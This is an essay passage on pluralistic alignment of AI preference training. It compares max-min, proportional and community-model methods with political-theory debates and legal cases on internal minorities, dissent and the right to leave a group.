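Max-min training offers the most to small groups in principle, but the accuracy of a group's reward model depends on the data from that group. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated an experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues in which a small model writes film reviews. A simulated majority likes positive reviews and a simulated minority likes short ones. The minority had to supply about 20% of the feedback before max-min training brought it near parity with the majority. Below that share, the training was still meant to help the minority but relied on a poor estimate of its preferences.

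Mukherjee and colleagues' solution is to learn what the groups have in common from everyone's judgments, and to use each group's own judgments only for the differences. For example, devout and secular people may both want a kind and clear answer about the wedding, and a model can learn that from all 100 of them. In a second film-review test, where the minority supplied only 1% of the data, the minority's score was 0.687 with the shared method, 0.590 with ordinary max-min, and 0.808 with training on the minority's true preferences.

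Results were less clear on school mathematics problems, where the minority liked long explanations. The shared method did better when the minority's share was 10% or less, but ordinary max-min did better at 15% and 20%. The 20% threshold therefore applies to one task and is not a general law. The group's share may not be what matters either, since in Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis the error depends on how many judgments a group supplies, and a small share of a huge dataset could be enough.

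A developer can also collect extra judgments from a small group without giving it extra weight in the final policy. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) treats the choice of whose feedback to collect as a separate problem. That choice may matter more to the ten people who prefer M than the formula does. Separate reward models also cost more to train, and according to *MPO* (2025), balancing them can make training unstable.

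Averaging raters' preferences can do harm even when groups are the same size. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters in three equal groups, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. One shared reward model predicted their choices correctly 46.9% of the time, while separate models for three clusters of raters reached 67.9%. The better explanation may be that no single score can represent conflicting tastes. The paper describes the problem as a majority dominating minorities, but each group began with 20 raters.

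### Answers in proportion to support

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a group as everyone with the same first choice, so nobody has to recognise the group in advance. If w(y) is the share of people whose first choice is y, and π(y) is the probability that the model gives that answer, the paper's population-proportional rule requires π(y) ≥ α × w(y) for every answer, with α as close to 1 as possible. At α = 1, the rule gives the same 55/35/10 split as distributional pluralism.

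This resembles liberal consociation, in which any party list that wins enough votes gets seats. But a party with one seat in ten can bargain over every law, while a user who wants M gets it one time in ten and has nothing to bargain with the other nine.

Perfect proportionality usually can't be achieved, because annotators compare pairs of answers and don't state a first choice. Kim and colleagues instead use an upper limit on the share of people who would put each answer first. Everyone whose first choice is answer M will pick M over any other answer, so their share can't exceed the lowest share of votes M gets in any comparison. The algorithm finds this limit for each answer and has the chatbot give answers in proportion to their limits.

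Suppose everyone who prefers S or R ranks M second, and the ten who prefer M split evenly between S and R. The worst results are 55% for S, 35% for R and 45% for M, which add up to 135%. The chatbot then gives S 41% of the time, R 26% and M 33%. Only ten people prefer M, but it gets a third of the answers because the comparisons don't record that most of its votes came from people who preferred something else.

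| Rule | S / R / M, % of answers | A approves | B approves | The ten approve | People who get their own answer, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either average | 100 / 0 / 0 | 75% | 33% | 0% | 55 |
| Max-min, two blocs | 50 / 50 / 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 45 |
| Max-min, three groups | 33 / 33 / 33 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33 |
| Exact proportionality | 55 / 35 / 10 | 50% | 42% | 10% | 43.5 |
| Proportionality from pairs | 41 / 26 / 33 | 37% | 31% | 33% | 35 |

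Kim and colleagues tested their proportional rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred ordinary RLHF's recommendations to a random choice 78% of the time, but at least one film with supporters was never recommended. They preferred the proportional rule's recommendations to a random choice only 60% of the time, but the rule gave every film at least 49% of its fair share. It was also harder to manipulate. A group that misreported its preferences could raise its favourite's share by 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF, and by less than 0.1 points under one version of the proportional rule.

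The evidence from language models is weaker. When Kim and colleagues trained a small model on simulated preferences among ten colours, their method gave the worst-served group only 9% of its fair share, while ordinary preference training gave it almost nothing. When GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and the groups differed in expertise, the worst-served group got 14% with their method and 13% with ordinary training. The gain was larger when the groups differed in style, from 38% to 50%. These experiments don't test whether real people with different values would feel better represented.

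### Decisions made before the weighting

All these rules assume the developer has a sensible estimate of what each group wants. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Raters disagreed about 85% of the time, and men found the answers 18% less toxic than women did.

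But women also disagreed with each other, as did men. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, agreement about toxicity was 0.38 within each sex. It was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each of four other groups: liberals, conservatives, White raters and Black raters. A reward model for any of these groups would reduce a good deal of disagreement to one view.

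Ali and colleagues then trained seven models on the ratings of one group at a time. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the models' toxicity score by 0.035. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the score for emotional awareness by 0.049. The groups' judgments carried over into the models, but the effects were small.

The way the researchers handled disagreement among raters had a larger effect than the raters' gender. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with a model that had no such training. Taking the majority's rating for each answer lowered it by 0.158, and using only answers on which all the raters agreed lowered it by 0.039. The gap between keeping every rating and taking the majority's is more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Keeping every rating also gives the model more examples to learn from, but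 averaging the ratings, which leaves only one per answer, still lowered toxicity by 0.229. Five-point ratings also worked better than a choice between toxic and not toxic.

A developer who takes a majority vote on each answer therefore discards some dissent before applying any rule for weighing groups. But the study doesn't show that keeping all the ratings represents people more fairly. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' toxicity, and many of the raters could still find a less toxic model too cautious.

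### One model that answers by group

Most of these trade-offs arise because every user gets the same mix of answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a single policy that can answer differently depending on the user's groups. Training a separate policy for each group is not simple, because a user may belong to more than one, such as bloc B and people under 30, but can receive only one answer.

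Their algorithm learns from one comparison per user. The groups can overlap, but the developer has to name them in advance. With enough data, the algorithm guarantees that the average member of each group wouldn't much prefer any fixed mix of answers to the answers the group gets. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the best fixed mix would have given the worst-served group 8% more satisfaction than the algorithm did. For a method that ignored groups, the figure was 28%.

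The guarantee gets weaker as a group gets smaller, for the same reason as in max-min training. The guarantee also compares the policy with the best fixed mix for the group as a whole. For bloc B, that mix is always giving R, which only 20 of its 30 members want.

### Separate models for separate communities

A developer can go further and give each community its own model. The idea comes from *Modular Pluralism* (2024), in which researchers at the University of Washington and New York University connected a large language model to six smaller ones. They trained each small model on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news outlets or the discussion site Reddit.

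When a user asks a question, each community model writes a comment, and the large model can use the comments in three ways. It can summarise them all, choose the one that best fits a perspective the user has asked for, or calculate how likely each answer is given each comment and combine the results. The combined result is Σ w_i d_i, where d_i is the set of probabilities from comment i and w_i is that community's share of the population. This is another size-weighted average, but the chatbot gives answers in these proportions instead of always giving the most likely one.

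On average, the system covered 68.5% more of the relevant values than the alternatives, and it is easy to extend. Adding a model trained on Asian or African cultural material brought answers closer to survey results from those regions, by 5.2% and 6.7% respectively. With only the six original models, the improvement was largest for the United States and smallest for Nigeria, as expected given their mostly American sources.

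Giving communities their own models resembles autonomy, under which each community runs its own schools or applies its own family law, but no community ran these models. The researchers chose the sources, and nobody on Reddit had agreed to speak for the left or the right. The large model also controlled the final answer. On average, only 51.2% of the community models' comments were reflected at all in that answer, and about a third of its sentences contained material that none of those models had supplied.

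The system works as intended only if each small model accurately represents its community. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, calls this a strong assumption that is difficult to test. A community's online posts may not reflect what its quieter members think, and correct population weights can't fix that. Success in one field also may not carry over to another. In *VITAL* (2025), a test on health questions, modular pluralism scored 15.15 with a small Llama model, while prompting alone scored 23.69. Replacing the main model with one specialised in mental health lowered the modular score to 12.00.

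In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) tested how well models can represent communities at a much larger scale. They collected discussions from 6,919 Reddit communities and gave 17 models a profile of each one. When the models had to pick the comment a community liked best, usually from four, DeepSeek-V3 was the most accurate at 40.3%, and GPT-4o scored 38.6%. Yet GPT-4o was right 84.3% of the time when it was shown how a community had divided its support and asked to identify the community. Recognising a group from its opinions was evidently easier than predicting those opinions. Current models may be more accurate, but the ones tested did worse on small communities, which have the most to gain from a model of their own.

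The benchmark has its own problem with faithfulness. Lin and Wei had a language model write each community's profile from its 50 most popular posts, so the profile favours whatever the most active voters like. They estimated opinions from upvotes, but people may upvote a comment because it is funny, even if they don't agree with it. They also justify using communities by saying that members share values closely, but members disagree considerably in their data. Their measure of disagreement averages 1.54, where an even split among four comments would score 2.

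Some communities and countries build AI themselves, which at least settles who is responsible for it. Neither of the following projects depends on its users sharing values. Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster owned by Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, built Māori-language speech recognition from recordings that speakers contributed, and it controls who may use the data. In September 2025, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model whose training text covers more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh.

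Longbeard's Magisterium AI is closer to a model for a value bloc. It answers questions from a library of Catholic documents and cites them. Its faithfulness is easier to check because anyone can compare an answer with the cited document. But it is faithful to the Church's teaching rather than to what Catholics think. A chatbot run by bloc B's clergy on the same principle would presumably give R to all 30 members, including the 10 who prefer S.

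## Members who disagree with their own group

Ten members of bloc B prefer S (decide for yourself), and 15 members of bloc A prefer R (follow the religious rule). These 25 people disagree with their own bloc. Political theorists call such people internal minorities, meaning members of a recognised group who disagree with its dominant view or are worse off because of it. Whether a designer notices them depends largely on how he finds out what each bloc values.

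### Where a group's official values come from

A developer who wants a profile of bloc B can ask its leaders, read its official texts, take the most common answer in a survey, or average what its members have written, but each method misses different people.

| Source | What it captures | Members it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | The views of people in office | Those with little chance of office, often women and the young |
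| Official texts | Doctrine as of the last revision | Reformers, and people who follow only part of it |
| Most common survey answer | The largest set of identical answers | Everyone who answered differently, sometimes most members |
| Average of a body of text | The views of people who write a lot | People who write little or in another language |

In *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression, and the State*, Spinner-Halev describes a feminist complaint that group rights often become rights for the group's leaders, who are often men with traditional views. India, for example, lets religious communities apply their own marriage and divorce law. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, the political theorist Susan Moller Okin describes a 73-year-old Muslim woman there whose husband, a successful lawyer, divorced her after 40 years. The country's Supreme Court ordered him to support her under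 a general law against leaving people destitute. After an outcry among Muslims, the government passed a law in 1986 to overturn the decision. It treated the protesters' view as the Muslim view, although the woman was Muslim too. India's courts have since interpreted the 1986 law more generously toward divorced women.

Averages can misrepresent a group in other ways. Suppose bloc B's members rate from 0 to 10 how binding the wedding rule is. If the 20 who prefer R say 9 and the other ten say 0, the average is 6, a rating that no member gave. Averaging text also gives more weight to members who write more. If five R supporters write 40 posts each and the other 25 members write one each, only ten of the 225 posts, or 4%, support S, although a third of the members do.

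If the chatbot answers by bloc, even an accurate survey does not help the 15 R supporters in bloc A. They agree with 20 people in bloc B about the wedding, but the chatbot gives them S and gives those 20 people R. R has 35 supporters altogether, more than bloc B has members, yet the system treats it as the view of one bloc.

### Okin's objection to group rights

Okin (1998) argues in *Feminism and Multiculturalism* that defenders of minority cultures had paid too little attention to women. She starts from Kymlicka's premises that a secure culture gives people self-respect and the means to choose how to live. She replies that a girl's place within her culture matters at least as much as whether the culture survives. If the culture teaches her to defer to men and prepares her for a single role, protecting it does not give her more choice.

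Kymlicka refuses to support internal restrictions, such as denying girls an education. Okin thinks this is not enough, because most discrimination happens at home and doesn't break any public rule. Parents may expect a daughter to do the housework while her brother studies, or decide whom she marries. Minority groups also tend to want control over marriage, divorce, custody and inheritance, the areas of law that affect women most. Okin cites Laurie Olsen's study of an urban high school in California, where immigrant boys tended to feel they could choose between two cultures, while girls felt they had to keep to the old one and learn to manage in the new one.

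Okin admits that no culture, majority or minority, treats men and women equally at home. But she concludes that when a minority culture is more patriarchal than the society around it, its women may be better off if the culture dies out or, preferably, changes.

The magazine *Boston Review* published a version of this argument with replies from other scholars. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, objected that it is patronising to assume that women who reject feminism have been indoctrinated, though he accepted that some have. Bonnie Honig pointed out that practices such as veiling can help women enter public life. Homi Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, complained that critics too often portray minorities as helpless subjects of their cultures and overlook the discrimination minorities face in Western countries.

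The legal scholar Janet Halley argued in Boston Review that Okin's objection was too narrow. Every culture constrains children, because parents, including feminist parents, cannot raise a child without passing on habits and assumptions the child did not choose. Halley also criticised Kymlicka for excusing restrictions that a group does not intend, such as those that common ownership of tribal land places on members who want to move away.

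In *Susan Okin Responds*, Okin denied that she wanted to eliminate cultures. She opposed special rights meant to guarantee that a culture continues, and expected its fate to depend mostly on how its members used their individual rights. This answers the charge that she was hostile to minorities, but not Parekh's question about what to do when a woman says she is content.

Okin proposed that nobody should grant a group rights without consulting its women, not just its elders or men. But she notes that an older woman can owe her standing to having raised her daughters traditionally, so a developer who consulted only older women might never hear what the daughters think.

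### Green's argument

Leslie Green's *Internal Minorities and their Rights* (1994) makes a more general argument that does not depend on sex. A minority claims rights against the majority because it is weaker and because the majority's decisions can damage its members' important interests. But people who disagree with their minority's dominant view are weaker still, since they are outnumbered both in the wider society and in their own group. If weakness and important interests justify the minority's claim against the majority, they also justify a claim by these dissenters against their own group.

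Suppose bloc B asks the developer not to let the 55 people who prefer S decide what its members hear. The ten members of B who prefer S can use the same reasoning against the 20 who prefer R. The 20 might answer that a congregation has no police and is much less dangerous than a state. But a member may depend on the congregation for friends, work and a marriage, and its disapproval may frighten him more than a fine would.

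The argument is hard to reject without being inconsistent. It also has no obvious stopping point, since the ten could disagree among themselves about something else, and so on down to a minority of one. However, it does not settle who may enforce a dissenter's rights against the group, which was the main issue in the best-known legal case about an internal minority.

### Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez

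Santa Clara Pueblo is a Native American tribe in northern New Mexico, with about 1,200 members living on its land in the 1970s. In 1939 its council decided that when a member married an outsider, their children would belong to the tribe if the father was the member, but not if the mother was.

Two years later, Julia Martinez, a member, married a Navajo man. Their children grew up in the Pueblo, spoke its language, Tewa, and took part in its religious ceremonies. But they could not vote in tribal elections, hold secular office or inherit their mother's home, and they had no right to stay after her death. Some children of male members grew up far away and spoke no Tewa but were still members.

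The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Martinez v. Santa Clara Pueblo* (1975) traces the membership rule to a sudden rise in mixed marriages that strained the Pueblo's resources. The council had considered each case separately when such marriages were rare, but it then adopted a fixed rule, drawing on an older custom by which name and residence usually followed the father. But by another custom, the children of unmarried Santa Clara women were members, so Martinez's daughter Audrey would have belonged if her parents had never married.

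Martinez first asked the council to recognise Audrey in 1946. From 1963 she petitioned constantly, formed a committee with other women and got the Pueblo to hold a special meeting of all its members. When none of this worked, she and Audrey sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, in which Congress barred tribes from denying anyone under their authority equal protection of tribal law.

The trial judge upheld the rule. He reasoned that a tribe defines itself by deciding who belongs, and that a court that overruled the tribe, even for good reasons, would "destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it". The court of appeals disagreed, partly because the rule was recent and poorly identified who was culturally Santa Claran.

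In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–1, without deciding whether the rule was discriminatory. It held that the tribe was immune from such suits, and that Congress had let federal courts enforce the act only when a tribe detained someone. Congress had wanted to strengthen members' rights but also tribal self-government, and had rejected proposals for wider federal review. The Court also thought that lawsuits would be expensive for poor tribes, and that tribal courts and councils could apply the act themselves. But the council was Santa Clara's highest judicial authority, so Martinez could appeal only to the body that had made and kept the rule.

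Some women harmed by the rule still welcomed the decision. Rina Swentzell, a Santa Clara woman who had married an outsider, recalls in Valencia-Weber, Swentzell and Petoskey (2015), *40 Years of the Indian Civil Rights Act*, that "the community went up in joy". Her children were not members, but two of them lived in the Pueblo in houses that everybody accepted as theirs. She wanted the Pueblo itself to change the rule, in its own way. The legal scholar Gloria Valencia-Weber adds that nobody evicted the Martinez family. She also mentions the Onondaga Nation, where clans follow the female line and the children of men who marry outsiders lose some membership rights.

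Members eventually voted overwhelmingly to change the policy, according to *Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012). Santa Clara Pueblo's *Title IV* (2025) shows that the council repealed the rule on December 18, 2014. A child born since then can join through either parent, with the council's approval. People born before then whom the rule excluded have to apply, and the form asks whether they have ever disobeyed the council. According to Santa Clara Pueblo's *Tribal Enrollment Code* (2026), the council still does not have to give reasons for its decision, and no court can review it.

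The repeal supports Swentzell's view that a community can correct itself, but it came 51 years after Martinez began her campaign. The trial judge wanted the people of Santa Clara to decide because they "must live with the decision every day". Audrey also had to live with it, but she had no vote. The judge's argument is a good reason to prefer the Pueblo's judgment to a distant court's, but not to leave out the people most affected.

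The case for tribal self-government rests on the fact that tribes existed as peoples before the United States and have had to defend their institutions against outsiders ever since. A bloc that a developer assembled from survey data has no such history. The developer wrote bloc B's profile, so correcting it to include the ten S supporters doesn't overrule a government. The case for leaving a profile alone would be stronger if a real tribe or church had written it for itself.

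### Dividing authority over a member

In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar proposes a way to respect a group's authority without leaving its members entirely subject to it. The group and the state would each control part of an area such as family law. A religious court might decide whether a couple is still married, while a state court divides the property. A member who got no adequate remedy from one authority could take that part of the dispute to the other, under rules agreed in advance. Shachar hopes that the risk of losing cases to the other would push each authority to treat people better.

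The plan would have helped the divorced woman in India, since the religious authorities could have ended her marriage without also deciding whether she had enough to eat. The plan fits the Santa Clara case less well. A state court could in theory have let Audrey keep her mother's house while the Pueblo decided whether she was a member, but the Pueblo had made its membership rule partly to control who used its limited land.

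Switching also requires money, information and courage. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that states have often helped trap women in minority communities, for example by making it hard for them to get welfare or legal aid. She thinks a state should remove those barriers before imprisoning the women's relatives, a punishment many of the women would not want.

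Authority over a chatbot's answers could depend on the type of question. Bloc B's clergy could decide how the chatbot explains the religion's teachings, and each user could decide which values it applies when giving them advice. All 30 members would then get the same account of the rule, but the ten who support S would not have to accept R as advice about their own lives.

### Four protections an AI could offer

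Fixed rights, which no group setting can remove, would matter most if a group ran its own chatbot. The clergy could tell theirs not to argue for S, but it would still have to tell the man with the wedding invitation that it was leaving out other views. Anthropic's constitution for Claude already has some such guarantees. Whatever a business or church instructs, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when a life is at risk. These rights would prevent a group from running a completely closed service, which some religious teachers would consider a serious loss.

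Whether such rights work depends on enforcement. Martinez had a legal right to equal treatment, but no outside court could enforce it. A chatbot user may not know that the system has broken a rule, so someone would have to test it by posing as a dissenting member under each group's settings. There is little evidence so far on how well models would protect these rights when a group's instructions conflict with them.

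Showing the spread of views is a milder measure. The chatbot would report that about two-thirds of bloc B's members would follow the rule and a third would leave the choice to the individual, instead of stating one belief for the whole bloc. The group would no longer appear united, and in a small congregation people may try to guess who the dissenters are.

There is good evidence from outside AI that such information can change behaviour. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found that most young married men in Riyadh privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men did. Among the men told the true figure, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. But support was the majority view among those men, whereas the ten S supporters in bloc B are outnumbered, so the figures might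 discourage them. The chatbot would also need a survey of actual members, since language models often exaggerate how much a group's members agree.

Letting a user's stated view override their group label would help the most people. An AI that answers by bloc and gives S to the unaffiliated satisfies 65 of the 100 people. If a fraction q of the other 35 say what they want and get it, the AI satisfies 65 + 35q people, or 82.5 if half do. The group loses influence over members who disagree, though it can still explain its teaching to them.

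The evidence that stating a view protects members who disagree with their group is encouraging but mixed. For the models that Jiang and colleagues trained, people's own statements were a better guide than demographics. But when Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, stated values only pushed it further towards the group's centre. A developer would therefore have to check that a member's stated view prevails over the group's.

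The override also does not help people who stay silent. A daughter who shares an account with her parents may not dare to type what she thinks. If she says she is happy to let them choose her husband, the chatbot has no reliable way to tell whether she means it or is afraid to say otherwise. Parekh's objection is a reason to take her at her word, and Okin's is a reason to make sure she knows she could refuse. A chatbot can do both if it does not keep raising the matter after she has answered.

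Giving dissenters standing in writing the group's profile goes further than surveying them. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, defines standing as the ability to influence, contest, revise or appeal decisions about a system, not just to supply data. In an example from his own work on images of public spaces, participants proposed 634 concepts, reduced them to six criteria, such as safety and comfort, and then compared thousands of pairs of images. A majority vote turned the comparisons into training targets. People preferred the resulting model to the original more often than the reverse, but many comparisons remained neutral. Mushkani warns that a neutral answer may hide a disagreement that should not be forced into a preference.

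Mushkani proposes an audit covering, among other things, who chose the categories and who can appeal against them. He based it on the literature, 11 expert interviews and three of his own urban projects, and presents it as a preliminary, unvalidated framework. The evidence from politics is not very encouraging. Zucker cites the reform of family law among India's Parsis, which made the rules fairer to women but was led by liberal men, with no women taking part. Martinez had many chances to address her council and still lost, which suggests that being heard does little for dissenters unless they also have some power over the result.

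One way to give them that power would be to let any quarter of a bloc add its own view to the profile. The 15 R supporters in bloc A and the 10 S supporters in bloc B would just qualify. Both profiles would then contain R and S, and would differ only in how many members held each view. This would be a serious loss for the majority in each bloc, because the chatbot could no longer give one answer as the bloc's own.

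## Leaving a group

A bloc that refuses to include a minority view in its profile can tell its dissenters that they are free to leave. Many political theorists think this right of exit largely settles what outsiders owe to members of strict religious or cultural groups. Weinstock (2005), in *Beyond exit rights*, sets out the reasoning before questioning it. On this reasoning, if a group treats a woman harshly and she stays when nothing objectively stops her from leaving, the state should infer that, all things considered, she values membership more than an end to the harsh treatment. Outsiders then have no reason to interfere on her behalf.

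### Kukathas's single right

Kukathas, who would prefer the state not to recognise groups at all, makes exit the foundation of his theory. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he pictures a free society as islands in a sea of mutual toleration, where each island is a community under its own authority. Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'*, quotes him as calling the freedom to leave a person's "only fundamental right". In his view, all other rights either follow from it or are for the community to grant. People may leave simply because they want to, and they needn't have thought independently about how to live. Kukathas points out that many people don't value such independence, and that even those who do owe much of what they cherish to whim or accident.

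According to Zucker, Kukathas would let a community force its members to marry, refuse standard medical treatment for children and leave them illiterate, as long as members can leave without being killed. *Are there any Cultural Rights?* (Kukathas, 1992), which gives an earlier version of the theory, ruled out cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. But Leslie Green, in *Rights of Exit* (1998), remarks that this exception seems unmotivated given the rest of the argument. Kukathas does require that there be a wider society open to people who leave.

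The theory is attractive mainly because it spares officials from deciding which ways of life are oppressive, a judgment they can get wrong. In 2008, Texas removed 439 children and young women from a ranch belonging to the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints (FLDS), a polygamous sect, after allegations of rape and forced underage marriage. Ben-Porath (2010), in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, notes that the removal went against some of the women's stated wishes. The Texas Supreme Court later held that the state had not justified removing all the children.

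### What staying shows

We can use Bloc B to test whether staying implies acceptance. Suppose each of its ten members who prefer S (decide for yourself) would gain 4 units of well-being by leaving. The first would also lose 1 unit, the second 2, and so on up to 10, because some have friends and work elsewhere while others would lose their home. The three who would lose less than 4 leave. The fourth would break even, so assume he stays.

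Only 20 of the 27 people who stayed accept R (follow the religious rule), so an outsider who took staying as acceptance would count seven too many. Those seven still prefer S, and we have learned only that they would lose at least 4 by leaving. Support for R inside the bloc has risen from 67% (20 of 30) to 74% (20 of 27), though nobody has changed their mind.

Even if the bloc became much harsher, staying would reveal little about whether a member was content. If each dissenter stood to gain 8 by leaving, four more would leave, but the three who would lose 8, 9 and 10 by doing so would stay. The exit argument implies that these three are content, but the bloc could treat them worse than anyone else without losing them.

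Green has another objection, which applies even if leaving is easy. Agreeing to be a member doesn't mean agreeing to everything the group does. A man may love his congregation's prayers and music but think its marriage rule is cruel. Most members also never agreed to join, since they were born into the group.

Green also compares groups with states. Citizens of most countries may emigrate, but hardly anyone thinks this entitles a government to abolish free speech for those who stay. Kukathas replies that people can freely take on large risks. Green accepts this but asks whether leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving a country that members need no other rights. Leaving a congregation may not be that much safer for someone whose family, job and home all depend on it.

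Still, a theorist cannot demand that people lose nothing by leaving a group. Ben-Porath cites Jacob Levy's remark that a culture people could leave without losing anything would not be a culture. In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Brian Barry sorted these losses by what a state can do about them. A Catholic who leaves the Church loses its sacraments, and no law can change that. His old friends may stop calling, and a state could prevent this only by forcing people to be friends. But if his employer dismisses him for leaving, the state can forbid the dismissal or make the employer pay compensation.

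Property is a harder case. Hutterites, a Christian people who live in farming colonies, own their goods in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), two men expelled from their colony sued for a share of its assets. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected their claim in order to protect the group's religious autonomy. A Hutterite who works in a colony for thirty years may therefore leave with nothing. A court could reduce that loss only by changing the common ownership that the colony regards as part of its faith.

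### Those with most reason to leave

In the bloc B example, how hard it was for each person to leave had nothing to do with how badly the bloc treated them. In reality the two are often related. Okin made this objection in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). Zucker draws on it to describe what many minority women would need before they could leave: money, contacts, the majority's language and some knowledge of how its institutions work. A group that keeps women at home keeps them from acquiring these things. Women can also face worse penalties for leaving. A Bedouin woman in Israel who divorces may get no support from her own relatives, and under the Islamic law that applies to Muslims there, the father gains custody of boys over seven and girls over nine.

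Suppose a daughter in bloc B would gain 8 by leaving but lose 10, while a prosperous man would gain 2 and lose 1, so he leaves and she stays. Someone who judged the bloc by who leaves would conclude that it treats men worse than women.

Fagan argues that leaving can also harm a person's sense of who she is. He cites research by Sawitri Saharso on Hindustani women in the Netherlands whose husbands abused them. Dutch law let them divorce, but they had grown up believing that a wife must obey her husband and that marriage made a woman an adult. Their parents' families often would not take them back because of the disgrace. Fagan's evidence shows that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are. He accepts that many people leave and live well afterwards.

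Kukathas anticipates this objection. In his view, people are free if they may act on their preferences, wherever those preferences came from. That keeps his theory consistent, but it means a woman counts as free even when her upbringing has made leaving unthinkable. Outsiders can then infer very little from her staying about whether the group treats her acceptably.

Other defenders of exit try to make it more realistic. William Galston sets four conditions: people must know that other ways of life exist, be able to compare them with their own, be free from brainwashing, and be able to take part in another way of life. Spinner-Halev asks for less, mainly basic schooling, health care, freedom from physical abuse and an awareness that a mainstream society exists. Zucker objects that both leave the woman to manage alone once these conditions are met. She also doubts that every country has a wider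 society to enter, since an Arab woman in Israel who leaves her community does not simply become a member of the Jewish majority.

Zucker proposes treating exit as a matter of degree instead. A woman might withdraw from one practice and keep the rest of her religion, and if enough others do the same, the practice may change. The man with the wedding invitation could skip the ceremony and go to the dinner, leaving one rule, or part of one, while staying in his congregation. Partial exit is more realistic than a mass departure, though it depends on how much deviation the group will tolerate.

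Ben-Porath looks at what happens after people leave. Some of the FLDS's "lost boys", as the press called them, left by choice, while the sect's leader sent others away so that there would be fewer young men than young women. Many then struggled with unemployment and drugs. Ben-Porath proposes "entrance paths", such as the help with housing, health care and education that some immigrants receive. Spinner-Halev had suggested that Hutterite colonies keep a small fund for members who leave. Ben-Porath thinks the public should pay instead, because the wider society gains the member the colony loses. This is fairer to the colony, and people who want to leave don't have to ask the group for money.

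### Children who have not yet chosen

The exit argument applies only to people who could have left, which excludes young children. How a group raises them also affects whether they can leave later. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of three Amish children, two aged 15 and one aged 14, whose parents took them out of school after the eighth grade. State law required them to attend until they were 16, but the parents thought high school would endanger their faith and way of life.

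The Court ruled for the parents. Wisconsin had argued that children who later left the Amish would be poorly prepared for life outside. The majority called this speculative and thought that people raised to be reliable and hard-working would find jobs. It also declined to decide what would happen if a child wanted to go to high school against the parents' wishes, because the state had prosecuted the parents and there was no evidence of such a conflict.

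In a partial dissent in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, Justice William O. Douglas objected that the case concerned the children's future more than their parents'. Frieda had testified that she agreed with her parents, so Douglas joined the majority in her case. Barbara and Vernon had not testified, and he would not decide their cases on their parents' religious claim. According to Foster (2009), three other justices explicitly disagreed with him.

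Asking the children would have been better than assuming their views, but a 14-year-old who has known only one community can't easily compare it with others, and may not want to contradict her parents in court. Galston's conditions would support more schooling. Ben-Porath would rather leave the community's upbringing alone and have Wisconsin pay for adults to resume their education, including someone who leaves the Amish at 25. Her plan intrudes less on families, but it helps only people who already want to leave, and others might have wanted to if they had stayed at school.

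### How leaving weakens protest

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). He argued that easy exit tends to weaken voice. If the parents who care most about a bad state school move their children to private ones, the school loses its most effective critics, and its managers may even welcome the drop in complaints. Loyalty can counteract this by keeping people long enough to press for change.

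Bloc B shows the same effect. Suppose any quarter of a bloc can add its view to the profile. The ten supporters of S qualify at first, as a third of the bloc. After three leave, the remaining seven make up 25.9% and still just qualify. If one more leaves, the remaining six are only 23% of the 26 members, and S disappears from the profile. If leaving were half as hard for everyone, seven could leave. That would be good for those seven, but the three left behind would be 13% of a bloc that was 87% in favour of R.

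Exit can also strengthen voice, because a complaint is more effective when backed by a believable threat to leave. William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder (2017) built a formal model in which voice works only if the person can leave and the organisation needs them to stay. Their example is the Wallenbergs, a family that controlled about 40% of the Swedish stock market. Swedish governments kept taxes on invested capital low partly because the family could have taken its money abroad.

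Which of these claims holds depends on whether the organisation wants to keep the people who are complaining. A government that depends on a family's investments wants the family to stay. Bloc B's leaders might want to keep their three dissenters if the bloc's weight in training depended on its size, since it would shrink from 30 people to 27 without them. But if the leaders mainly want the bloc to present a single view, they benefit when the dissenters leave. The model also assumes that people have already organised, and they may be more likely to organise when they cannot escape the problem individually. Julia Martinez spent decades petitioning Santa Clara Pueblo because she wanted her children to belong to it. If she had moved away, the council would have had one less reason to reconsider its rule.

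### Leaving a label in an AI

When the group is only a setting in a chatbot, people can leave it without losing a home or a family. The developer causes most of the remaining costs that Barry describes, so the developer can remove them. A user needs at least five things.

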